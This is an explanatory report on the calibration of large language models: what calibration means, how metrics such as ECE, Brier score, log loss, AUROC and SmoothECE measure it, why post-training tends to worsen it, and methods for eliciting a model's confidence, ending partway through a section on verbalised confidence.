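# Calibration of large language models: how it is measured, why tuning harms it, and what user studies add

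## What it means for a language model to be calibrated

A large language model is calibrated when its confidence in its answers matches how often those answers are right. If it gives a thousand answers with 80% confidence, about 800 of them should be correct. The model is overconfident if only 600 are correct and underconfident if 950 are. The confidence may be a figure in the model's reply or a probability that the model computes internally and the user never sees.

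The idea of calibration is older than language models, and its standard example is weather forecasting. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician A. P. Dawid considers all the days on which a forecaster put the chance of rain at about 30%. If the forecaster is well calibrated, it should rain on 30% of those days over a long run. The same holds for the other forecasts, so a plot of the observed share of wet days against the forecast probability lies on the diagonal. Dawid notes that experienced weather forecasters are, on the whole, well calibrated.

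For a language model, an answer takes the place of the day and correctness takes the place of rain. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, state the condition this way: among the predictions made with confidence *p*, a fraction *p* are correct. In symbols, for every level of confidence *p* that the model uses,

P(answer is correct | confidence = *p*) = *p*,

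where the vertical bar means "given that".

Calibration applies to a set of answers. One rainy day does not show that a 30% forecast of rain was mistaken, nor does one wrong answer show that a model's 80% confidence was. Calibration therefore depends on which questions are in the set. Suppose a model gives 80% confidence to every answer, and gets 95 of 100 easy questions right and 65 of 100 hard ones. It is right on 80% of all 200 questions, so it is perfectly calibrated over the full set, but it is underconfident by 15 points on the easy questions and overconfident by 15 points on the hard ones.

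The calibration of real models also depends on the questions and their format, so a claim that a model is calibrated means little without those details. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) found that their largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions with lettered options. When they replaced the last option with "none of the above", calibration and accuracy both fell, because the model chose that option too rarely. They also trained models to predict whether they would answer a given question correctly. Models trained only on trivia made very well calibrated predictions on new trivia questions, but their predictions on arithmetic and programming tasks were often poorly calibrated.

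### Accuracy, calibration and discrimination

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, and a model can be calibrated at any level of accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give the example of a model that always reports a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. Kadavath and colleagues found no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration across the tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, although both tended to improve as models grew.

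The model that always reports 0.7 gives no hint as to which of its answers are wrong. It lacks discrimination, which means that its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) illustrates the difference between calibration and discrimination with a place where it rains every other day. The table shows three forecasters for that place, each following a fixed rule.

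| Forecast on wet days | Forecast on dry days | Calibrated? | Separates wet from dry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | Yes | Perfectly |
| 50% | 50% | Yes | Not at all |
| 75% | 25% | No, off by 25 points each time | Perfectly |

Anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella would prefer the 75%/25% forecaster to the one who always says 50%, even though only the second is calibrated. Calibration doesn't require any expertise. Foster and Hart cite Foster and Vohra's 1998 theorem that a forecaster can guarantee calibrated forecasts whatever the weather.

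Calibration is also easier to repair than the ability to tell cases apart. If it rains on only 40% of the days with a forecast of 70%, the user can read every 70% as 40%. In a guide to checking weather forecasts, Zhu and Ebert point out that statistical correction can always restore calibration (which meteorologists call reliability) in principle, but cannot improve a forecast's ability to tell situations apart. The same repair works on language models. *BAS* (2026) tested five of them on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and found gaps between confidence and accuracy that typically averaged 60 to 90 percentage points. A correction fitted on a separate sample of questions reduced the gaps to low single digits. How well such a correction works in practice depends on how closely the sample resembles the questions users later ask.

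Calibration does not guarantee discrimination, which is how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. For example, a model with 90% accuracy that reports 90% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated but flags none of its errors. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that two models with 90% accuracy are not interchangeable, because a model whose confidence tracks its correctness flags the 10% of answers that are wrong. That is a good reason to want informative confidence, but it requires discrimination.

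### How a model produces text

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. More exactly, it predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Given "So long and thanks for", the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. It then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until it produces a special token that marks the end. A chatbot generates its answer in the same way, by continuing the text from the user's question.

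The conversion from scores to probabilities has an adjustable setting, the temperature. If *u*ᵢ is the score of token *i* and τ is the temperature, the probability of that token is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*u*ᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*u*ⱼ/τ).

Jurafsky and Martin work this through for a toy vocabulary of four words, with scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5:

| Next word | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 | τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
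| all | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| your | 0 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| that | 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

A low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely word, and a high one spreads it almost evenly across all the words, but their ranking never changes. Researchers can therefore use temperature to correct overconfidence, because it can make a model look more or less confident without changing which answer it favours. When Kadavath and colleagues examined a model tuned to be a helpful and harmless assistant, its probabilities looked badly miscalibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three sets of questions.

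These probabilities are about text, so reading them as confidence in an answer takes some care. In a multiple-choice question, the next token is a letter such as B, and its probability can stand for the model's confidence in option B. Open questions are harder because the same answer can be worded in different ways, as Kadavath and colleagues observe with "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". The model divides its probability among all such wordings, so the probability of any one of them can be low even when the answer is hardly in doubt. Researchers have devised several other ways to obtain a confidence, including asking the model for one.

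### The stages of training

Jurafsky and Martin describe four stages in the training of a modern language model. Everything after the first goes by the name of post-training.

In pretraining, developers have the model predict each token in a very large body of text, mostly from the web, using the tokens before it. The penalty for each prediction is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. In the example above, the penalty is −log 0.44, or about 0.8, if the text continues with "all", and about 2.5 if it continues with "that". After each batch of text, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside its network, to lower the average penalty. The penalty depends directly on the probabilities, which is important to theories of why pretrained models are calibrated.

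This stage produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably do as the user asks. Jurafsky and Martin cite an early model that continued the prompt "Translate to French: The small dog" with "The small dog crossed the road." To address this, developers use instruction tuning, which trains the base model further on tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions, each with a suitable response. The penalty is the same as in pretraining but applies only to the tokens of the response. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) shows how much post-training as a whole changes a model's output. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base model Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush and then continues with text about governors, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with full post-training, names Bush, gives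 the dates of his two terms and stops.

Preference tuning uses comparisons. People, or another model, look at two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first use these comparisons to train a reward model, which gives any response a single score *r*. The usual version assumes that a judge prefers response A to response B with probability

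exp(*r*_A) / (exp(*r*_A) + exp(*r*_B)),

so that a lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance of being preferred. The language model then generates many responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which dates from 2023, pursues the same goal without a separate reward model, by adjusting the language model on the pairs themselves.

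The comparisons reward whatever the judges liked, which need not be true or express a fitting degree of doubt. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce some pairs from a widely used dataset. For a question about what malaria is, the judge reasonably preferred a definition to a response that professed ignorance. For a question about whether ketchup counts as a smoothie, the preferred response opens with an admission of not really knowing and then makes a false statement about American food labels, while the rejected response is just "Yes". A few pairs cannot establish a tendency, but these do show that a comparison carries no information about how often answers given with a particular level of confidence are right.

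The newest stage of training is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model works on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems, and receives a reward when its response is correct. In the basic form of this method, though, a correct answer gets the same reward whether the model gives it confidently or hesitantly.

Developers no longer keep strictly to this order. According to Lambert, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model first on more than 100,000 examples of worked reasoning, then with verifiable rewards, then on about 800,000 further examples, and finally with both verifiable rewards and preference scores. In some 2026 recipes, developers train ten or more specialist models and merge their skills into one. This complicates research on calibration, because comparing a base model with the finished assistant measures the effect of the whole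 sequence. To find which stage changed the model's calibration, researchers need either copies of the model saved during training or a separate experiment.

### Why it matters, and what remains to be explained

Calibration matters in practice because, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress, users see a model's generated text and not the probabilities behind it. The same is true of many automated agents, in which a language model calls other programs and passes its output from one step to the next. A doctor or lawyer who reads a confident wrong answer has no warning that it needs checking, and in a chain of agents a confident early error carries over into later steps. Even a model whose internal probabilities are well calibrated can mislead the people and agents that rely on it if its wording does not reflect those probabilities.

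The rest of this report covers how to measure calibration, why tuning harms it, and what user studies add to automated scores. Measurement is partly a mathematical problem, because the available scores respond to different properties, and partly a choice about what should count as the model's confidence.

The harm that tuning does to calibration is fairly well documented. *BaseCal* (2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions in three model families and found the post-trained versions consistently worse calibrated, even on questions that call for a free-form answer. The cause is less settled. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reviews two possible causes from earlier work. Reward models may favour confident responses whether or not they are correct, and tuning may narrow the model's output to the answers people prefer, at the expense of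 others that might be right. Theory can explain why pretraining should produce calibration and why training for reward need not. Measurements before and after tuning establish that calibration changed, and experiments that alter one part of the training at a time can trace the change to a cause. Observations of models now in use can show whether the problem persists in products whose training is largely secret.

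None of that evidence involves readers, so a model could do well on every automated score and its users could still trust it too much. Experiments with people are needed to test whether they read a model's "probably" as the level of confidence its accuracy warrants, and whether they then follow its right answers and reject its wrong ones.

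## The scores used to measure calibration

Every score in this section uses the model's confidence in each answer, a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) counts 82 major measures. Research on language models relies on a handful of these, and even they can rank two models in opposite orders.

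Suppose that two models answer the same 100 questions and each gets 70 right.

- Model A gives 50 answers with a confidence of 0.9, of which 40 are right, and 50 answers with a confidence of 0.6, of which 30 are right.
- Model B gives every answer with a confidence of 0.7.

Model A is overconfident by 10 points on half of its answers. Model B, like the forecaster who always says 50%, is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination.

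### The reliability diagram and expected calibration error

A reliability diagram plots the share of right answers against confidence. In practice, confidences take many values, so researchers usually sort the answers into bins, such as those with confidence between 0.8 and 0.9, and plot one point for each bin. As in Dawid's plot of rain forecasts, the diagonal stands for perfect calibration, and points below it show overconfidence. Błasiok and Nakkiran (2023), in *Smooth ECE*, trace the diagram back to meteorologists' tables. In one from 1920, Hallenbeck grouped six months of rain forecasts into ranges such as 10–20% and recorded how often it rained in each. Model A's diagram has one point on the diagonal, at a confidence of 0.6, and one below it, at a confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.8. Model B's diagram has a single point, which is on the diagonal.

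Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average distance of the points from the diagonal:

ECE = Σ_b (*n*_b / *N*) × |acc_b − conf_b|.

Here *N* is the number of answers, *n*_b is the number in bin *b*, and acc_b and conf_b are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. Model A has an ECE of ½ × |0.8 − 0.9| + ½ × |0.6 − 0.6| = 0.05. Model B has an ECE of 0, the best possible. ECE is by far the most common measure of calibration in the literature, according to *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024), so a comparison of these two models would often favour Model B, even though its confidence is useless as a warning.

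### The Brier score and log loss

The Brier score does without bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence *c* and the outcome *y*:

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σᵢ (*c*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)².

At 0.9 confidence, a right answer adds 0.01 to Model A's total and a wrong one adds 0.81. The average over all 100 answers is 0.205 for Model A and 0.21 for Model B. Lower is better, so Model A is now slightly ahead.

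Perfect calibration does not bring the Brier score down to zero, as Model B shows. Only a model that is always certain and always right can score zero, so the Brier score reflects accuracy as well as calibration. A decomposition that Lane describes separates the ingredients:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy in each group of answers, so a low value is good despite the name. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's accuracy and the model's overall accuracy. It measures how well the model's confidence separates more accurate groups of answers from less accurate ones, so a high value is good. Uncertainty is the overall accuracy multiplied by the overall error rate, here 0.7 × 0.3.

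| | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.205 |
| Model B | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Model A's overconfidence adds 0.005 to its Brier score, but its more confident answers are more often correct, which lowers the score by 0.01. Relabelling every 0.9 as 0.8 would correct the overconfidence and reduce the score to 0.20, whereas no relabelling could improve Model B's score.

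The decomposition works well here because many answers share exactly the same confidence. Lane points out that when every answer has a different confidence, each forms its own group, resolution and uncertainty cancel out, and the reliability term equals the whole Brier score. For most real models, researchers must bin the answers before splitting the score, which brings back some of the problems of ECE.

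Log loss applies the penalty used in pretraining to the question of whether an answer is right:

log loss = −(1/*N*) Σᵢ [*y*ᵢ log *c*ᵢ + (1 − *y*ᵢ) log(1 − *c*ᵢ)].

On log loss, Model A scores 0.609 and Model B 0.611, so the order is the same as on the Brier score. The two scores differ mainly in how they penalize confident mistakes. The Brier penalty for a single answer never exceeds 1. The log penalty for a wrong answer is 2.3 at a confidence of 0.9, 4.6 at 0.99 and infinite at 1. The infinite penalty makes some sense, since a forecaster should not call a possible event impossible. But Lane warns that a few data points can dominate the result, including questions where the answer key is wrong. Log loss is also awkward to use with confidence that a model states in words, because a single wrong answer given as "100% certain" makes the average infinite.

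### Proper scoring rules

The Brier score and log loss are both strictly proper scoring rules. A scoring rule is proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the true probability, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse one.

The algebra for the Brier score is short. If an answer has a probability *q* of being right and the model reports *c*, the expected penalty is

*q*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *q*)*c*² = (*c* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

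The term *q*(1 − *q*) does not depend on the report, and (*c* − *q*)² is zero only when *c* = *q*. The model therefore does best by reporting *q* exactly.

Small changes to a score can destroy this property. If researchers used the absolute difference |*c* − *y*| instead of its square, the expected penalty for an answer with a 70% chance of being right would be 0.7 − 0.4*c*, which is lowest at *c* = 1. A model trained on that score would learn to express certainty about any answer that is more likely to be right than wrong.

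ECE is not strictly proper, because a model can get a perfect score without reporting the true probabilities. If the true chances of success for Model A's two groups of answers are 0.8 and 0.6, reporting those figures gives an ECE of 0, but so does reporting 0.7 for every answer. A developer tuning a model for ECE alone would have no reason to prefer the more informative reports. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that the developer could push ECE towards zero just by having the model report its overall accuracy every time.

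### AUROC and the accuracy-rejection curve

AUROC measures discrimination alone. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = P(*c*_right > *c*_wrong) + ½ P(*c*_right = *c*_wrong).

Model A has 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, which make 2,100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 800 pairs, the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 300, and the two tie in 1,000. Counting each tie as half, AUROC is (800 + 500) / 2,100, or about 0.62. With Model B every pair is a tie, so AUROC is 0.5, which is chance level. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so if Model A's were 0.45 and 0.3 instead of 0.9 and 0.6, its AUROC would still be 0.62, although its calibration would be far worse.

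The accuracy-rejection curve shows the practical value of discrimination. Researchers discard a model's least confident answers and plot the accuracy of the rest against the share discarded. Model A's accuracy rises from 70% to about 73% when a quarter of the answers are discarded and 80% when half are. Model B's curve stays flat at about 70% because its confidences are all equal, so answers can only be discarded at random. A hospital or law firm could use such a curve to decide how many answers to pass to a human expert.

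| | Model A | Model A with 0.9 relabelled as 0.8 | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.205 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Log loss | 0.609 | 0.587 | 0.611 |
| AUROC | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy after discarding the less confident half | 80% | 80% | 70% |

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment than calibration, because it ignores whether the confidence figures match how often the answers are right. Which score is more useful depends on the decision. The figure needs to be right if someone is weighing a 10% risk of error against the harm a mistake would do. But a person with time to check only half of the answers needs to know which half to check, and Model A is better for that than Model B even before its figures are corrected.

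### The faults of ECE

ECE has several faults besides not measuring discrimination. For example, it depends on the bins and can jump when a model's confidence barely changes. Suppose that Model B's confidence shifts to 0.701 on its 70 right answers and 0.699 on its 30 wrong ones. With ten bins of equal width, the boundary at 0.7 separates the two groups. The right answers have 100% accuracy at a confidence of 0.701 and the wrong ones 0% accuracy at 0.699, so ECE rises from 0 to about 0.42. With five bins, all the answers fall in the same bin, from 0.6 to 0.8, and ECE stays close to 0. The Brier score hardly changes in either case. The example is contrived, but researchers do use different numbers of bins. Lane describes 10, 15 and 20 as the usual choices and calls them arbitrary, though one method of choosing the number from the data gave 14 for a set of 5,000 answers.

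ECE also tends to be too high when there are few answers per bin. If ten answers each have a 70% chance of being right, the share that is right will differ from 70% by 11 points on average, just by chance. With 1,000 answers, the average difference is about 1 point. Chance can push accuracy above or below confidence, but ECE takes absolute values, so the differences in separate bins add up instead of canceling out.

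In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier. They drew 200 predictions, sorted them into 15 bins and calculated the expected calibration error (ECE), repeating this a million times. The measured ECE was systematically large, although the true error was zero. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, so a small test set may hide much of the difference between a well-calibrated model and a mediocre one. The bias also makes ECE values from test sets of different sizes hard to compare.

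Using more bins shows the relation between confidence and accuracy in finer detail but leaves fewer answers in each bin, so it does not necessarily improve the estimate. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) shows that even with the best number of bins, the upper bound on the estimate's error falls only in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of test examples. Halving the bound therefore takes eight times as many examples.

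Wide bins have the opposite problem, because errors inside them can cancel. Suppose a model gives 50 answers at 0.82 confidence and is right on 45, then gives another 50 at 0.88 and is right on 40. It is underconfident by 8 points on the first group and overconfident by 8 points on the second. A bin from 0.8 to 0.9 has an average confidence of 0.85 and an accuracy of 0.85, so it contributes zero to ECE even though the more confident answers are less accurate. Narrower bins would reveal these errors, but no choice of bins can reveal errors that cancel between easy and hard questions answered with the same confidence.

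Finally, ECE does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. Model A is overconfident, with an average confidence of 0.75 and an accuracy of 0.70. A model with the same accuracy but an average confidence of 0.65 would be underconfident, yet it could have the same ECE of 0.05. Lane describes a signed version of ECE that shows the direction of the error by dropping the absolute value, but overconfidence in one bin can then cancel underconfidence in another. Someone who wants to know whether tuning makes models overconfident therefore needs both ECE and the difference between average confidence and accuracy.

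### SmoothECE and other repairs

SmoothECE replaces the bins with a moving average. Błasiok and Nakkiran take the difference between outcome and confidence for every answer and average it over answers with similar confidence, giving the closest ones the most weight. SmoothECE is the total size of these averaged differences:

smECE_σ = ∫ |(1/*N*) Σᵢ *K*_σ(*t*, *c*ᵢ)(*y*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ)| d*t*.

The weighting function *K*_σ is a bell curve, adjusted at the ends of the scale from 0 to 1, and its width σ determines how far the averaging reaches. Since there are no bin boundaries, a tiny change in confidence can no longer change the score by much. In the example with 0.701 and 0.699, the right and wrong answers are so close together that they are averaged with each other, and SmoothECE stays near zero.

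The smoothing width affects the score, much as the number of bins does, but the method sets it automatically, in proportion to the calibration error it finds. A SmoothECE of 0.05 means that some adjustment would make the model perfectly calibrated while changing its confidence by no more than 0.05 on average. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) uses SmoothECE to measure the calibration of language models.

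Simpler corrections to ECE still use bins. Roelofs and colleagues found that ECE was less biased when each bin held the same number of answers than when each covered an equal range of confidence. They also tested estimating the part of ECE that comes from chance and subtracting it, which worked best for perfectly calibrated models. Another version, which worked best for miscalibrated models, uses the largest number of bins for which accuracy still rises with confidence from bin to bin. For ten image classifiers, choosing by ordinary ECE led to the most effective way to correct the model's confidence in three cases, while choosing by the rising-accuracy version did so in seven.

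*V-ECE* (2026) avoids the upward bias by fitting a correction to the model's confidence on one part of the data and measuring how much the correction helps on the other part. If the model was already calibrated, an apparent improvement due to luck on the first part should not carry over to the second. However, a poorly fitted correction makes the estimated error too small.

### One answer or all the options

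In a multiple-choice test, a model assigns a probability to every option. Researchers may score only the option it chose, or treat each option as a separate prediction that is right or wrong. The resulting calibration scores can differ by a factor of two or more.

Suppose a model gives 0.7 to its chosen option and 0.1 to each of the other three, and is right on 60 of 100 questions. If only its chosen options are scored, its ECE is |0.6 − 0.7| = 0.10. Scoring every option gives 400 predictions. The 100 predictions at 0.7 are still off by 10 points. The 300 at 0.1 include the 40 remaining correct options, so 13.3% of them are correct and the gap is 3.3 points. The weighted average of the two gaps is 0.05, so the ECE is halved even though the model and its answers are the same.

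The Brier score varies even more. It is 0.25 for the chosen answers, 0.15 averaged over all the options, and 0.60 under the original definition, which adds up the options without dividing by their number. A useless forecast also scores differently under each convention. A model that gives 25% to each of four options scores 0.19 when researchers average over the options, so a score that would be respectable for chosen answers could mean that the model has learned nothing.

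Scoring every option shows how a model treats the answers it rejects, which matters when someone wants to know the runner-up. But if the four probabilities add up to 1, their average is always 0.25, and exactly one option in four is correct. Average confidence then equals average accuracy, so comparing the two cannot reveal overconfidence in the answers the model gives.

Some published calibration measurements cover only the model's chosen answer, while others cover every option. *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (2023) computes ECE for the predicted answer. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026), which tests models on sorting users' requests by purpose, computes its Brier score for only the chosen label. Kadavath and colleagues include every option in their calibration charts but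 only the most likely one in their ECE, to bring it closer to figures in other work. Their ECE therefore can't be read off their charts.

Even a stated scoring convention may need checking. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* describes scoring all four options, and reports a Brier score of 0.416 for a tuned version of Google's Gemma 3 4B that answered 58% of the questions correctly. Averaged over four options, the squared error cannot exceed 0.5 on a question the model gets wrong or 0.25 on one it gets right, so the highest possible score at that accuracy is about 0.35. The reported score fits the convention of scoring only the chosen answer much better, since a model that was always certain of its answer would then score 0.42. The paper's comparison between models may well stand, but its description alone is not enough to safely compare its scores with those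 of other papers.

How researchers compute a model's confidence can matter as much as which calibration score they use. Rasmussen and Qin (2026), in *When Calibration Depends on the Scoring Rule*, had language models sort 2,000 sentences from medical abstracts under five headings, such as "background" and "methods". Each heading is three to five tokens long. Adding up the log probabilities of a heading's tokens gives the log of the model's own probability for the whole heading, but this tends to favour short headings. Many researchers instead average the log probabilities per token, a rule of thumb that adjusts for length.

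Switching from the sum to the average reversed which of two models appeared better calibrated. The mean ECE of BioMistral, a model with extra training on biomedical papers, rose from about 0.10 to 0.29, while that of an instruction-tuned Mistral model fell from about 0.24 to 0.10. Accuracy changed by at most 1.4 percentage points. The comparison also reversed under the Brier score and log loss, so using a proper scoring rule does not prevent this problem. Rasmussen and Qin compared the models before any temperature correction, which might remove the reversal.

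### Why free-form answers are hard to score

All these scores require knowing whether each answer is right. In multiple-choice tests, mathematics and programming, answers can be checked against an answer key or with a test program. Free-form answers are harder to check, because a program that looks for an exact match with the answer key will reject a correct answer that is worded differently.

Errors in marking answers distort measured calibration. Suppose a model is right on 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, but the marker rejects one in ten correct answers because of their wording. Measured accuracy falls to 81%, and a perfectly calibrated model appears overconfident by 9 points. A marker that accepts wrong answers raises measured accuracy and can hide real overconfidence.

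Researchers often use another language model to mark answers because it can recognise different wordings of the same answer. Nakkiran and colleagues use one to reduce each response to a short answer before comparing it with the key. They then group repeated responses by meaning to obtain semantic confidence, the share that agree. This handles differences in wording better than exact matching does, but the second model's errors can affect the calibration score.

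Partly right answers are also hard to score, because each answer must be marked 1 or 0. Suppose a short biography contains ten facts and nine are correct. If one error makes the whole response wrong, a confidence of 90% looks far too high, but if each fact is marked separately, 90% is exactly right. Both rules are valid, but they measure different things, and it may be unclear which one the model's confidence refers to. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense regard the definition of confidence and correctness for open-ended text as unsolved, and recommend reporting calibration on tasks with clear marking in the meantime.

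### Confidence when the wording changes

A good calibration score does not guarantee that a model's confidence responds to the right things. Ideally, confidence would change when the meaning changes but not when only the wording does. As early as 2020, *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* found that language models' confidence was sensitive to the phrasing of candidate answers, and that calibration improved when each answer appeared in several phrasings.

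Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested this with ten ways of estimating confidence, 11 language models and four sets of factual questions. They kept each question fixed and worded the instructions around it in ten ways, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". They also sampled ten answers to each question and had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge which ones meant the same thing. They then measured how much confidence varied between equivalent instructions and between equivalent answers, and how much more it varied between answers with different meanings. They call this last measure sensitivity.

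The table gives their results for four of the methods on SciQ, a set of science questions, averaged over the models. The spreads are standard deviations of confidence, so a spread of 0.08 means confidence typically varied by about 8 percentage points.

| Source of the confidence | ECE | AUROC | Spread across equivalent instructions | Spread across equivalent answers | Sensitivity to meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
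| Attention patterns inside the model | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Classifier that reads the model's internal state after the question | 0.06 | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Token probabilities of the answer | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Classifier that reads the model's internal state after the answer | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.21 |

Token probabilities were well calibrated, with an ECE of only 0.08, yet they varied by as much between differently worded answers that meant the same thing. Most methods were steadier than this, and Xia and colleagues found that low sensitivity was the more common failure. For example, the classifier that reads the model's state after the question can predict that the question is hard, but it gives the same confidence whether the model then answers "Paris" or "Rome".

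A method that gives every answer to a question the same confidence can still score well. Xia and colleagues showed this by simulating 100,000 questions of varying difficulty, each with ten answers. They set the confidence in every answer to the chance of success on that question, ignoring the answer itself, and got an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. The AUROC was high because easy questions received higher confidence than hard ones. Such confidence values would help a user decide which questions to take elsewhere, but not which of two conflicting answers to the same question to believe.

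High sensitivity alone does not make a method good, because the formula ignores which answers are right. A method could score well by changing its confidence in the wrong direction. In the same simulation, a method that picked a confidence of 0 or 1 at random, with odds set by the question's difficulty, had a sensitivity of 0.18, higher than most of the real methods had on SciQ. The experiments also left out confidence based on agreement between repeated samples, and covered only short factual questions in English. Still, they identify a weakness that ECE, the Brier score and AUROC can all miss, because a test with one answer per question doesn't show what the confidence would have been if the model had answered differently.

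## Ways of obtaining a model's confidence

Researchers can obtain a language model's confidence in an answer by computing it from token probabilities, asking the model to state it, comparing repeated answers, or training a classifier on the model's internal state. No single number serves as the model's confidence, and these methods often give different values for the same answer.

Kadavath and colleagues use the example question "Who was the third president of the United States?" A model might reply "Thomas Jefferson" 50% of the time, "Jefferson" 15%, "It was Thomas Jefferson" 10%, "John Adams" 15% and "James Monroe" 10%. The table shows the confidence each method might then give for "Thomas Jefferson". The figures are illustrative.

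| Method | Confidence | Access needed | Extra cost | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole reply | 0.50 | Token probabilities | Almost none | Multiple choice |
| The same, adjusted for length | 0.71 | Token probabilities | Almost none | Short answers of varying length |
| P(True) | 0.80 | Token probabilities | One short request | Answers with many possible wordings |
| Verbalised confidence | 0.95 | Text only | A few tokens | Any question, if the numbers prove informative |
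| Semantic confidence | 0.70 | Text only | About ten more replies, and comparing them | Short answers that state one fact |
| Probe | 0.85 | Internal activations and marked answers | Training, then almost none | Questions like those in its training data |

### Token probability

For multiple-choice questions, *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (Nikas, Subramani and Mueller, 2026) keeps only the model's probabilities for A, B, C and D and rescales them to add up to 1. If B has a probability of 0.54 and the four probabilities total 0.90, the confidence in B is 0.60.

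A free-form answer usually has several tokens, so its probability is a product:

*p*(reply) = *p*(token 1) × *p*(token 2 | token 1) × … 

If "Thomas" has a probability of 0.50 and "Jefferson" is almost certain to follow, the product of the two probabilities is about 0.50. Length normalisation, the per-token averaging that Rasmussen and Qin tested, amounts to taking the *n*th root of this product, where *n* is the number of tokens. "Thomas Jefferson" scores √0.50, or 0.71. "It was Thomas Jefferson" has a probability of 0.10, but if it is four tokens long, its normalised score is 0.56.

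The raw product measures how likely one particular wording is, and the normalised score rises with every predictable token, so none of these figures is the probability that Jefferson was the third president. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) note in *Semantic Uncertainty* that length normalisation has worked in practice but has little theoretical justification so far.

*Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) tested models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, both in its usual form and with the options removed. With the options, the probability of the chosen letter separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, and did so better in more capable models. Without them, the length-normalised probability of the written answer was generally a poor guide to correctness, even in the more capable models.

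### P(True)

P(True) turns a free-form answer into a multiple-choice question. After the model has answered, a new prompt shows it the question and the proposed answer, and asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. The confidence is

P(True) = *p*(A) / (*p*(A) + *p*(B)).

If the model assigns a probability of 0.72 to option A (true) and 0.18 to option B (false), P(True) is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.18) = 0.80. The wording of the answer matters less with this method because the model judges the whole answer with a single token.

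Kadavath and colleagues tested P(True) on base models with up to 52 billion parameters. With no worked examples in the prompt, it was poorly calibrated and typically close to 50%. Adding examples mainly improved calibration rather than discrimination. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, but less for long answers such as computer programs.

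A model may find it especially hard to judge its own answers, since it already assigned them enough probability to generate them. Kadavath and colleagues found that models of every size could more easily tell right answers from wrong ones when smaller models had written them.

### Verbalised confidence

The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) had models give their best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that it was correct. For the example question, the reply might be "Thomas Jefferson" and "0.95". In another version, models chose from a list of phrases such as "almost certain" and "likely", which the researchers converted into probabilities using a survey of 123 people.

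Asking the model to state its confidence as a number works with any chatbot and needs only one reply. However, the model generates "0.95" in the same way as any other text, so the figure may not match the probabilities it assigned to the answer.

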